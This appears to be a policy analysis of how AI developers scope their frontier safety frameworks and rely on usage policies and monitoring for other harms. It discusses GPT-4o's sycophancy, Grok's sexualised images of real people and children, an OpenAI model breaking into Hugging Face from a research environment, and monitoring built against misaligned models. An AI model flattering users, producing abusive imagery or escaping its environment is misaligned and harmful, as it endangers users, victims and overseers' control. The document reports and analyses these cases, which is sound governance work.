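The best evidence that adding a risk category weakens a framework would come from a company that added one and kept records before and after. The framework would have weakened if the company's biological tests then became shallower, its reports came later or its managers approved more exceptions. Staff could also testify that work on a lesser harm had displaced work on a greater one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites such a case in its framework.

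The closest evidence that adding risk categories dilutes the others is Anthropic's trouble with three-monthly assessments, which supports only the general point that overloaded teams do worse work. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that a company may add a category but do little about it. Adding that category did not dilute the others, though. The Frontier Governance Framework defines its upper two tiers for biological weapons in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds.

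Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Google has a threshold for manipulation and Meta covers large-scale fraud, so an outsider could check whether they test less thoroughly for biological weapons than OpenAI does. But any difference might come from the companies' budgets, products or leaders rather than the number of risks their frameworks cover. Anthropic's retreat in 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the company might have retreated from a wider policy sooner, or at the same time for the same reasons.

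## Leaving other harms to usage policies and trust-and-safety teams

A short framework is easier to defend if other teams in the company deal with fraud, harassment and the other harms it omits, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that their teams do.

In the introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". OpenAI refers to its wider "safety stack". When it stopped tracking persuasion, it pointed to its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. Google relies on its AI Principles (a short statement of the values behind its AI work) and its other responsibility practices.

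A company can learn from societal impacts research how its models affect people and institutions, but that research doesn't stop misuse. For that, companies rely on usage policies, model training, and trust-and-safety teams that detect and act on misuse after release.

### From a written rule to a closed account

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who submits anything to its models, including people who reach Claude through another company's product. It prohibits some uses for everyone and sets conditions for high-risk uses. Rijo (2026), a trade journalist who compared the old and new texts, reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that a qualified person must review Claude's output in decisions about matters such as health, credit, housing and jobs, and that the customer must tell the person affected that AI played a part. An employer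 that ranks job applicants with Claude must therefore have a qualified person review the rankings before the hiring decision, and that reviewer could catch bias in the model's output.

Developers also train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and business customers can't override, from defaults, which they can. A model should refuse to help make a bomb, whatever instructions it is given. By default it should not insult the user, but it may if the user asks to be roasted. OpenAI tries to keep the number of hard rules small. Someone who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without a lecture. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI aims to have its models behave, usually up to three months ahead, so its current models don't always comply.

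Because refusals sometimes fail, companies also look for misuse as it happens. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes using classifiers, fixed rules and human review together. OpenAI checks every uploaded image against known child sexual abuse material, runs a separate classifier to find new material, and reports confirmed cases to the authorities.

People have to check the accounts the software flags, because even accurate software flags many innocent customers. Suppose scammers hold 100 of a service's million accounts, and the software catches 90 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 innocent accounts. The reviewers will receive about 1,090 accounts, and only about one in twelve will belong to a scammer.

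When Anthropic's Safeguards Team suspects a violation, the company can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. Its products also block some outputs in real time, though Anthropic notes that a block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. Customers with a legitimate need, such as security researchers, can apply for adjusted safeguards through a verification programme. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish threat reports describing some of the misuse they have found.

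Frontier safety frameworks depend on much of the same work. Anthropic expects that protecting a model against misuse for chemical or biological weapons will require refusals, quick action on Usage Policy violations, or both. OpenAI lists usage monitoring among the safeguards that could justify releasing a model at its High threshold. The frameworks add rules about what the company must show before release and whom it must satisfy.

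### How observed misuse changed Anthropic's rules

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The following month, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new section on deceptive campaigns, which took effect on 12 November.

Anthropic had already prohibited this activity, but its rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers both political and commercial deception. It forbids customers from hiding who is behind a message, amplifying content through fake accounts, or building tools for such a campaign. Rijo reports that it also forbids manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers. For example, a mattress company could not use Claude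 to fill 40 fake review sites with praise to try to get chatbots to recommend its mattresses.

Anthropic would have learned little about these campaigns from a capability test, because it already knew that Claude could write a news article or a product review. It learned who was running the campaigns, and how they combined ordinary writing with fake accounts and websites, by watching how customers used the model.

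Anthropic can also now restrict a customer if it suspects a violation, whereas under the 2025 text it could do so if it learned of one. The change should help it stop some campaigns earlier, but it increases the risk to innocent customers. In the earlier example, a company that suspended every flagged account would suspend about 1,000 innocent customers to stop 90 swindlers. Anthropic also added warnings and partial limits to its list of penalties, which let it respond to weak evidence without closing an account.

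Experience with a product can also lead a company to loosen its rules, and some of the other changes did loosen them. Rijo notes that Anthropic removed its blanket ban on using personal data to target individual voters. The company also took automatically generated content for publication off the high-risk list, where it had required human review and a disclosure that AI was involved.

The written policy changes fairly slowly. The November text is the fifth version since September 2023, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same period. Enforcement can be much faster, because staff can block a new kind of scam the day they recognise it if an existing rule covers it.

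### Why monitoring suits ordinary misuse

The best argument for dividing the work this way is that whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. A bank may ask a model for a convincing fraudulent email to use in staff training, and a thief may ask for the same email to send to pensioners. A test of whether the model can write the email has the same result in both cases, but someone monitoring the accounts might see that the thief went on to request 600 versions, each addressed to a different person. OpenAI says more generally that a risk acceptable in one product setting may be high in another.

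Some failures are also so rare that a company is unlikely to find them before release. Suppose a model encourages a distressed user to do something dangerous once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a one in ten chance of producing even one example. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the model each day, about 1,000 people will receive such encouragement on the first day. OpenAI acknowledges that real use includes many unusual situations "that only show up at scale".

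Misuse also changes as people discover what a model can do and what its developer fails to block, so a list of fraud tests fixed before release would soon be out of date. OpenAI argued in 2023 that even extensive testing could not predict all the ways people would abuse its technology, and said it used what it learned from investigations after release to improve its policies and models.

Monitoring also lets a company act against the people responsible. If 100 customers in a million are scammers, closing their accounts leaves the service available to nearly everyone, while withholding the model would deny it to all million.

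These are good reasons to monitor products after release, but testing beforehand is still useful. Automated testing helps even with rare failures. In the example of the distressed users, 300,000 simulated conversations would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one dangerous answer, if they resembled real use. OpenAI already tests for ordinary harms before release. It had more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, look for problems in GPT-4o.

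Context matters for identifying catastrophic misuse as well as ordinary misuse. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus, and monitoring may help tell them apart. Developers still test for biological capability before release because missing one terrorist could cause a disaster they could not undo. Relying on monitoring therefore makes most sense when the first few failures do limited damage and the company can quickly prevent more.

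### What each system requires of the company

Frontier safety frameworks mainly set duties for the developer, while usage policies mainly set them for customers. OpenAI's Model Spec falls between the two, since it describes how a model should behave and also contains some promises by the company, such as never secretly instructing ChatGPT to compromise its objectivity.

The table compares the two systems at Anthropic and OpenAI as of early December 2026. For OpenAI's framework it uses version 2.

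| | Frontier safety frameworks | Usage policies, Model Spec and trust-and-safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds set in advance | Anthropic has four capability thresholds. OpenAI has High and Critical levels in three categories. | Anthropic lists prohibited and high-risk uses. OpenAI has hard rules and defaults, and sorts company-wide risks by whether it can tolerate them. |
| Power to stop a release | OpenAI may not release a model at High without sufficient safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. | OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let behaviour problems block a launch. Anthropic's Usage Policy provides for action against customers and outputs. |
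| Published results | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasoning for major releases. | Both publish reports on misuse. OpenAI also publishes scores for how well its models follow the Model Spec. |
| Outside review | Anthropic must obtain it for some Risk Reports, and for its compliance with procedure about once a year. OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them. | OpenAI uses outside testers before some releases and invites public comment on the Model Spec. |
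| Board oversight | Anthropic's board receives Risk Reports and approves changes to the policy. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees release decisions. | Anthropic's Safeguards Team enforces the Usage Policy. At OpenAI, staff from many departments approve changes to the Model Spec. |

The frameworks have more formal checks, but some are weaker than they may appear in the table. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. OpenAI promises outside testing of capabilities only when it considers deeper tests necessary and suitable testers are available.

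Other checks are stronger. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already create much of the danger, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The company also shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches anonymously. An employee who thought the company had understated a biological risk could therefore check the report and complain.

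Outsiders have less information about the product side. In its G7 submission, OpenAI described sorting risks, including bias and false information, into those it can accept, those that need mitigation and those so serious that it must redesign or avoid the product. These categories imply a kind of threshold, but OpenAI did not say where it draws the lines, so outsiders could not tell whether a particular model had crossed one.

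Outside reviews of the two systems may become more similar. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for every stage from research to public release. Better monitoring could help with both everyday misuse and the dangers in the Preparedness Framework.

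### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that this could endanger users' mental health, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used the new version.

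Monitoring succeeded in one respect, because OpenAI noticed the problem from public use and began to reverse the update within three days. Reversing it could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice, but it could protect nearly everyone who would have used the update later.

Before the launch, however, expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which quotes the company's explanations. OpenAI went ahead because users who had tried the update liked it. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

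Ten days before the update, OpenAI had said in its G7 submission that its evaluations of product risks, fairness and other matters could inform decisions about whether to release a model. That procedure could not help here because nobody had measured the risk, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against favourable signals from users. They would have had a stronger case under a rule that stopped any release if, for example, the model endorsed a reckless plan in more than one in 1,000 test conversations.

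OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. According to Constellation Research, a technology research firm, the company admitted that it had tested general behaviour less robustly and formally than the safety risks it tracked. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, as it would other safety risks.

OpenAI made that change without adding sycophancy to the Preparedness Framework, which supports its view that other procedures can deal with other harms. But the change also gave those procedures a power that had set the framework apart. Before April 2025, harms outside the framework were tested less rigorously, and this affected a release.

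In March 2026, OpenAI published tests covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, along with its models' scores over time. OpenAI said its wider evaluations also included sycophancy. Outsiders can use the scores to see whether behaviour is improving, but they can't tell from them how bad a result would have to be for OpenAI to delay a launch.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

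xAI already had rules against this. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. On 9 January 2026, the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but let the rest continue. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into X. In early February, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to make sexualised images of people, even after telling it that the people had not consented.

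xAI also had a frontier safety framework. The version of August 2025 dealt with malicious use, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and with loss of control. It even contained a numerical limit, under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. It set no limit for sexual images of real people, so a release decision under the framework would not have depended on how easily Grok produced them.

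The arguments for waiting to see how people use a product hardly apply to this case. The misuse was common, so xAI did not need millions of conversations to find it. A tester could have uploaded a photograph of a consenting adult colleague and asked Grok to replace her clothes with a bikini. Judging such requests also required little hidden context, because few people have a legitimate reason to publicly undress a stranger in a photograph. And xAI could have foreseen the problem, because people had been making fake nude images with other AI tools for years.

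The narrow scope of xAI's framework did not by itself cause the failure. OpenAI's framework also leaves out sexual images, but OpenAI described checks on every image upload and a way for public figures to prevent its models from generating their likeness. xAI could have tested its image feature and blocked these edits under its product rules, without setting a catastrophic-risk threshold for them.

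But the case undermines general assurances that companies deal with other harms elsewhere. Someone who read xAI's two policies in November 2025 would have seen that one covered weapons and the other covered sexual abuse, with no obvious gap between them. The second policy offered little protection, but a reader could not have discovered this without knowing how often Grok broke its rules in testing and whether anyone at xAI could delay a feature because of the results.

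## The case for a wider scope and doubts about the stated reasons

The Grok case is one reason to doubt that usage policies are enough. Some critics want developers to apply the same binding procedure to everyday harms as to biological weapons, while others complain that the frameworks miss catastrophes too. A less charitable view is that developers chose the limit because it serves their own interests.

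### Present harms and a binding procedure

In March 2023, about six months before Anthropic published the first framework, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, criticized an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. They said the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms from systems already in use, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted regulation that would require companies to disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results.

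Their complaint applies even more strongly to the frameworks, because a framework determines which harms can delay a launch. Critics can argue this without claiming that an insulting answer is as bad as an epidemic. Fraud, sexual images and biased decisions could each have their own limit, with a test before release, a named official who can refuse the release, and published results. The length of any delay could depend on how bad the harm is.

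Many of the people who suffer these harms are not the developer's customers. When a stranger alters a woman's photograph, she has no subscription to cancel, and a job applicant ranked unfairly by a model may never learn that the employer used one. A company that relies on complaints and lost sales will learn too little about such harms. Market pressure would not protect the victims of an epidemic either, which is one reason to want a binding procedure for weapons.

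A wider framework would also give a company practice at predicting harm and responding to it. Suppose a company predicts from its tests that a new voice model will lead to 200 reports of fraud a month, and 2,000 arrive. The company learns that its tests understated the danger tenfold and can correct them before the next release. Nobody can check a biological threshold this way without a disaster. The lesson might not carry over from fraud to pathogens, but the company would at least find out whether its managers act on a bad result.

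The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports part of this case. It found that the frameworks put less emphasis on risks such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. A developer could accept this finding and still say that its usage policy is the better place to address both risks.

Surveillance is the harder of the two to leave to existing law and account closures. The customer may be a government agency, and a government can change the law or decline to prosecute its own officials, so victims can't count on the law to protect them. Closing an account is also a much bigger step when the customer is a state that regulates the company. A limit published in advance would make it easier for the company to refuse.

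It is possible to prioritize present harms without setting thresholds for them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors come from companies such as Baidu and Huawei and from universities in several countries, sorts the risks of frontier AI into five areas. Its writers consider the most pressing concerns to be crime and other misuse, the integrity of information, and critical systems, where much of the harm is already occurring. They think researchers still know too little about what could trigger catastrophic and existential risks.

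Yet they recommend putting prompt response and containment first for harms that happen often and spread quickly, and setting capability thresholds in advance for harms whose consequences may be widespread and difficult to reverse. So although they consider everyday harms more urgent, they still reserve thresholds for roughly the kind of risk that developers chose. Their wording could arguably cover some everyday harms too, because the harm from millions of sexual images that strangers have copied is both widespread and difficult to reverse.

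The case for limits before release is strongest for harms that a developer can foresee and cheaply test for. Developers wouldn't have to add those harms to their existing frameworks, because a separate procedure with the same power to stop a launch would protect people equally well.

### Catastrophic risks missing from the frameworks

Other critics accept the focus on catastrophe but object that developers have applied it badly. Mowshowitz, for example, complains that OpenAI stopped tracking autonomous replication too soon. A company that justifies its short list of risks by the size of the harms should explain why it leaves out other harms of that size.

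In the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the risk management organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent means that a framework contains nothing relevant to the criterion, and 100 per cent means that it meets the highest possible standard. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

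One criterion is whether a company justifies leaving risks out of its framework. A company can meet it by covering cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and by dividing loss of control into more specific dangers. If it omits any of these risks, it must give strong reasons for each omission, based on research, disclosed threat modelling, or validation by named outside experts. It earns further credit for listing risks it might add later and the conditions for adding them.

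| Company | Score for justifying omissions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% |
| Anthropic, G42 | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere | 10% |
| Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | 0% |

Meta's 10 per cent is the most informative of these scores because OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's. Stelling and colleagues credit both companies with publishing criteria for including a risk, but find that neither explains why the risks it left out fail to meet them. OpenAI, for example, states that persuasion does not fit its criteria without naming the one it fails. OpenAI probably scored higher because it publishes its Research Categories, the sort of waiting list that earned further credit.

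Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded radiological and nuclear risks, AI autonomy and self-replication because it considered the studies of them immature. It still scored only 10 per cent, presumably because the evaluators wanted evidence as well as an explanation.

Google DeepMind's score is harder to understand. Stelling and colleagues describe it as the only company that covers all four areas, and they praise it for breaking down loss of control. That seems to meet the criterion without any justification. Perhaps they found the breakdown too thin. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and published their reasons for every score so that readers can disagree.

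The evaluation has other limits. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, and they scored documents rather than conduct. The criterion on omissions counts for 5 per cent of the total, so matching OpenAI on it would have raised Meta's overall score of 21 per cent by only two points.

More importantly, the evaluators' list contains only the dangers that frameworks usually cover. A company could get full marks for explaining its omissions without mentioning fraud or bias. The scores are therefore good evidence that most developers don't explain their choice of catastrophic risks, but not that everyday harms belong in a framework.

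The scores do support the complaint that companies prepare only for dangers they have already named. No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for unfamiliar risks before release. Meta and Cohere did better at looking for new risks in models already in use, each scoring 50 per cent.

Even a risk on the list can arise somewhere the company isn't monitoring. OpenAI tracked the risk of cyberattacks, but Constantin reports that it was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to the research environment where the danger arose.

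### Motives that critics suspect

Developers do not mention lawsuits or lobbying when they explain the scope of their frameworks, so people who suspect that these concerns influenced it have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

Platformer was criticizing the companies' lobbying when it described their 2025 submissions as wish lists of risks they did not want to be liable for, but frameworks invite the same suspicion. If a developer published a limit for dangerous medical advice and then released a model that exceeded it, an injured patient's lawyer could use the test results in court, whereas nobody can sue over an epidemic that has not happened. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but regard that exposure as part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

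There is little evidence that liability determined the scope. OpenAI has published material that could help a plaintiff, including reports on misuse, scores for how well its models follow the Model Spec, and an admission that it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. And the relief it sought from the White House concerned state rules on frontier models, not consumer claims.

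Other critics think developers emphasise catastrophe to shape regulation. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture", meaning that it sought rules to serve its own interests. Neither man is neutral, since Ng invests in AI start-ups and Sacks, a venture capitalist, was serving an administration that opposed state AI laws.

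Part of their charge is undisputed. Anthropic hoped that governments would require policies like its own, and California and New York have done so. They also allege that the companies wanted rules that would burden competitors or divert attention from their own products, but the content of the laws fits this motive poorly. California's SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, which spares most start-ups and open-source projects. If the companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would distract legislators from everyday harms, they failed, since most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

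Developers may also be committing themselves only on events that might never happen. Gebru and her co-authors come closest to this charge in their objection to hypothetical risks, although they wrote before any framework existed. Karnofsky presented the same feature as an advantage, arguing that a sceptic could accept an if-then commitment because it would demand little if the condition were never met. A company can reason the same way, since it gains a reputation for caution immediately and the commitment constrains it only if a model reaches the threshold.

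Some companies have loosened their commitments as the thresholds came closer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training. By Karnofsky's account, its leaders thought at the time that the next thresholds might be near. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, the hacking ability of Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

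Fortune (2025) reported a similar loosening at OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and now allowed high-risk models with suitable precautions. The change was smaller than it sounds. The 2023 framework rated a model's risk both before and after safeguards, so a dangerous model could already qualify for release if its safeguards lowered its rating enough.

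These cases show that companies revise awkward promises, but not that the companies expected never to have to keep them. Anthropic attributed its revision to the collective action problem among developers.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

The best evidence that even a narrow framework can burden the company that writes it comes from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run and moved its research into more secure environments. In its August statement, it wrote that this security work "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

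Its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covered. If the monitored work occupied half of a research cluster, monitoring it would take another 10 per cent of the cluster's computing power. The monitoring also interrupts people. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes.

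It is less clear how much of this the Preparedness Framework required, and the answer differs from one measure to the next. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI said its new approach builds on the framework and "extends beyond" it.

| What OpenAI did | Main occasion | What version 2 of the framework required |
|---|---|---|
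| Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra | The Hugging Face break-in | A review of safeguards that seem not to be working, but no pause |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Signs that Astra might be Critical | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical, and a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified a standard |
| Held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Both | Extra safeguards if the model was forecast to reach Critical, with no set delay |
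| Monitored all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Both | At High in cybersecurity, safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, with monitoring as one option |

The framework had little to do with the two-week pause. In August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the pause as a response to the break-in. The timing also supports this explanation. Axios reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in, later that week.

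OpenAI's treatment of Astra was closer to what the framework prescribes. On 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls, although a strict reader of the framework might have expected all development to stop.

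OpenAI could say in its defence that it had not yet confirmed Astra's Critical rating when it restarted the large run. It confirmed the rating four days later. It could also argue that the halt lasts only until it has specified a Critical standard, even if some teams have not yet met that standard. However, version 2 did not contain one, because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Outsiders could read about the new controls in the company's announcements, but they had no earlier rule to compare them with.

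People who want a wider scope can fairly point out that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks over a break-in that fell far below its own definition of severe harm. OpenAI's defenders can reply that the break-in mattered as a warning, because a more capable model that escaped in the same way might attack a hospital or a power grid.

Companies also accept such burdens when no framework requires them to. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and that one of its product managers said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. Yet Anthropic's RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks. Concern for its reputation, government pressure or caution might have led OpenAI to slow down as well.

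The framework probably helped OpenAI act more quickly and openly. The company had published a description of the Critical level sixteen months earlier, so it knew what to test for and could tell the public within a day what it was worried about. Without that description, managers could have spent weeks arguing over whether the results were alarming enough to mention.

OpenAI's experience is therefore strong evidence against the claim that developers choose only thresholds they will never have to act on. Astra reached the framework's highest level less than seventeen months after OpenAI issued version 2. That experience has little bearing on the suspicion that companies are protecting their current products, because OpenAI accepted these burdens to prevent hacking and loss of control. Answering that suspicion would require a launch delayed over fraud or bias.

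### Resilience outside the company

A framework governs what a developer does, but the damage from a dangerous model also depends on what others do. Societal resilience, meaning institutions' capacity to withstand and recover from harm, can limit what an attacker achieves even with a very capable model.

A capability threshold measures only part of the danger, because the harm a model can do also depends on how well its targets are defended. A model that finds software flaws threatens a hospital much less if the hospital patches its software within a day than if it takes six months. Patched software is harder to break into whichever model an attacker uses, while a company that withholds its own model doesn't stop an attacker from using another company's.

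Fixing software promptly protects only against flaws that somebody has already found. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws, and an organisation with up-to-date software could withstand most such attacks. But OpenAI also had experts test the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks.

The argument for resilience gives some support to a narrow framework, because many of the omitted harms need defences that a developer can't build alone, such as banks checking callers' identities more carefully. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it stopped tracking persuasion, writing that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

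But leaving a harm to society is reasonable only if society is preparing for it, and the evidence is discouraging. The World Internet Conference report assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses. A developer that leaves a harm to other institutions should therefore check whether they can handle it, and help them if they can't.

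Frameworks could require developers to help defenders. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must contribute to better cyberdefence when a model reaches High in cybersecurity, and to pandemic preparedness when one reaches Critical in biology. The framework sets no amount, deadline or test for either duty. A firmer duty might require the company to give the maintainers of important software 60 days with a new model before its general release, and to publish the share of serious flaws they had repaired by then. Similarly, a developer could help prevent fraud by letting banks test their caller checks against a new voice model before criminals can use it.

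Resilience will not replace thresholds for every danger. In describing the Critical level for biology, OpenAI warns of a new pathogen that could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards". Vaccines take months to develop and distribute even after scientists identify the disease, so holding back the model may be the only protection in the meantime.

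## Whether the criteria explain the choices: persuasion, cyberattack and nuclear weapons

Outsiders can check whether a company's published criteria lead to the list of risks it chose, though they cannot check its motives. Persuasion, cyberattack and nuclear weapons are useful tests because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google classify them differently. Fraud and bias are of little use because none of the three companies sets a threshold for them.

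Google has a threshold that covers each of these risks. OpenAI has one for cyberattack, studies nuclear weapons as a Research Category and has no category for persuasion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has no threshold for any of them. The companies read largely the same research, so the differences probably come from their criteria or from their judgement in applying them.

### Persuasion from 2023 to 2026

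OpenAI at first treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. Its December 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which OpenAI together described as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a personal conversation with each voter. OpenAI worried that a model could produce equally persuasive material at almost no cost, so it rated models by comparing them with human persuaders.

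| Level in 2023 | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Negligible effect, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | As persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Cheap, moderately skilled labour for political campaigns, marketers and scammers |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
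| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling nation-states |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk rating was Medium or lower in every category after safeguards.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, in the same document that introduced its five criteria. It wrote that the framework focuses on risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criterion they fail. The mention of severe harm suggests severity, but that does not fully explain the removal, because OpenAI had tracked persuasion under its 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, which already used the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars. Either OpenAI had come to expect less harm from persuasion, or persuasion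 failed a requirement new in 2025, such as the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI's other reason was that society has to solve much of the problem. It mentioned its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where a piece of content came from. But none of the five criteria concerns who is best placed to fix a problem. Software makers and hospitals also have to do much of the work of defending against cyberattack, and OpenAI could have treated persuasion as it treats cyberattack, by keeping a threshold and promising to contribute to better defences.

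OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category either, so its framework has no category for a model that could change the minds of large numbers of voters. The Research Category for long-range autonomy does include one form of persuasion. It covers models that could carry out a severe attack without human direction, including any "social engineering" (tricking people into giving help or access) that the attack requires. OpenAI would therefore study whether a model could trick an engineer into revealing a password during a cyberattack.

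The European Union and Google went in the opposite direction. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in version 3.0 of its framework. Google DeepMind wrote in the announcement that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies".

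Google writes in its current framework that manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both points could count against tracking persuasion. Google treats them as reasons not to demand very costly security against the theft of a model capable of manipulation, but it still sets a threshold for the capability. The allowance makes little difference in practice, because Google recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

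OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it listed harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, gives influence operations and election interference as examples, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. It wrote the framework partly to comply with the European code, so the listing is weak evidence that OpenAI regretted its April 2025 decision.

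Monitoring can uncover a customer who runs fake accounts, but the developer's records don't show how many people read or believed the messages those accounts posted on another company's network.

### What an experiment on persuasion could show

An experiment of the kind Karnofsky proposed, which compares a model with human canvassers, could help place the model on OpenAI's old scale.

A model that outperformed professional canvassers would rate above Medium, which required only the persuasiveness of typical human writing or a randomly chosen person. Whether it would rate High is less clear, because the 2023 framework did not define "country-wide change agent", its benchmark for that rating. If OpenAI had kept the category and its old rules, it would have to decide this before releasing such a model, because a High rating would prevent release until safeguards lowered it.

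An experiment would also need to distinguish open persuasion from covert persuasion, in which a chatbot slips its arguments into conversations about other things.

Open persuasion is easier to notice. People who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them can look for opposing arguments and complain if it misleads them.

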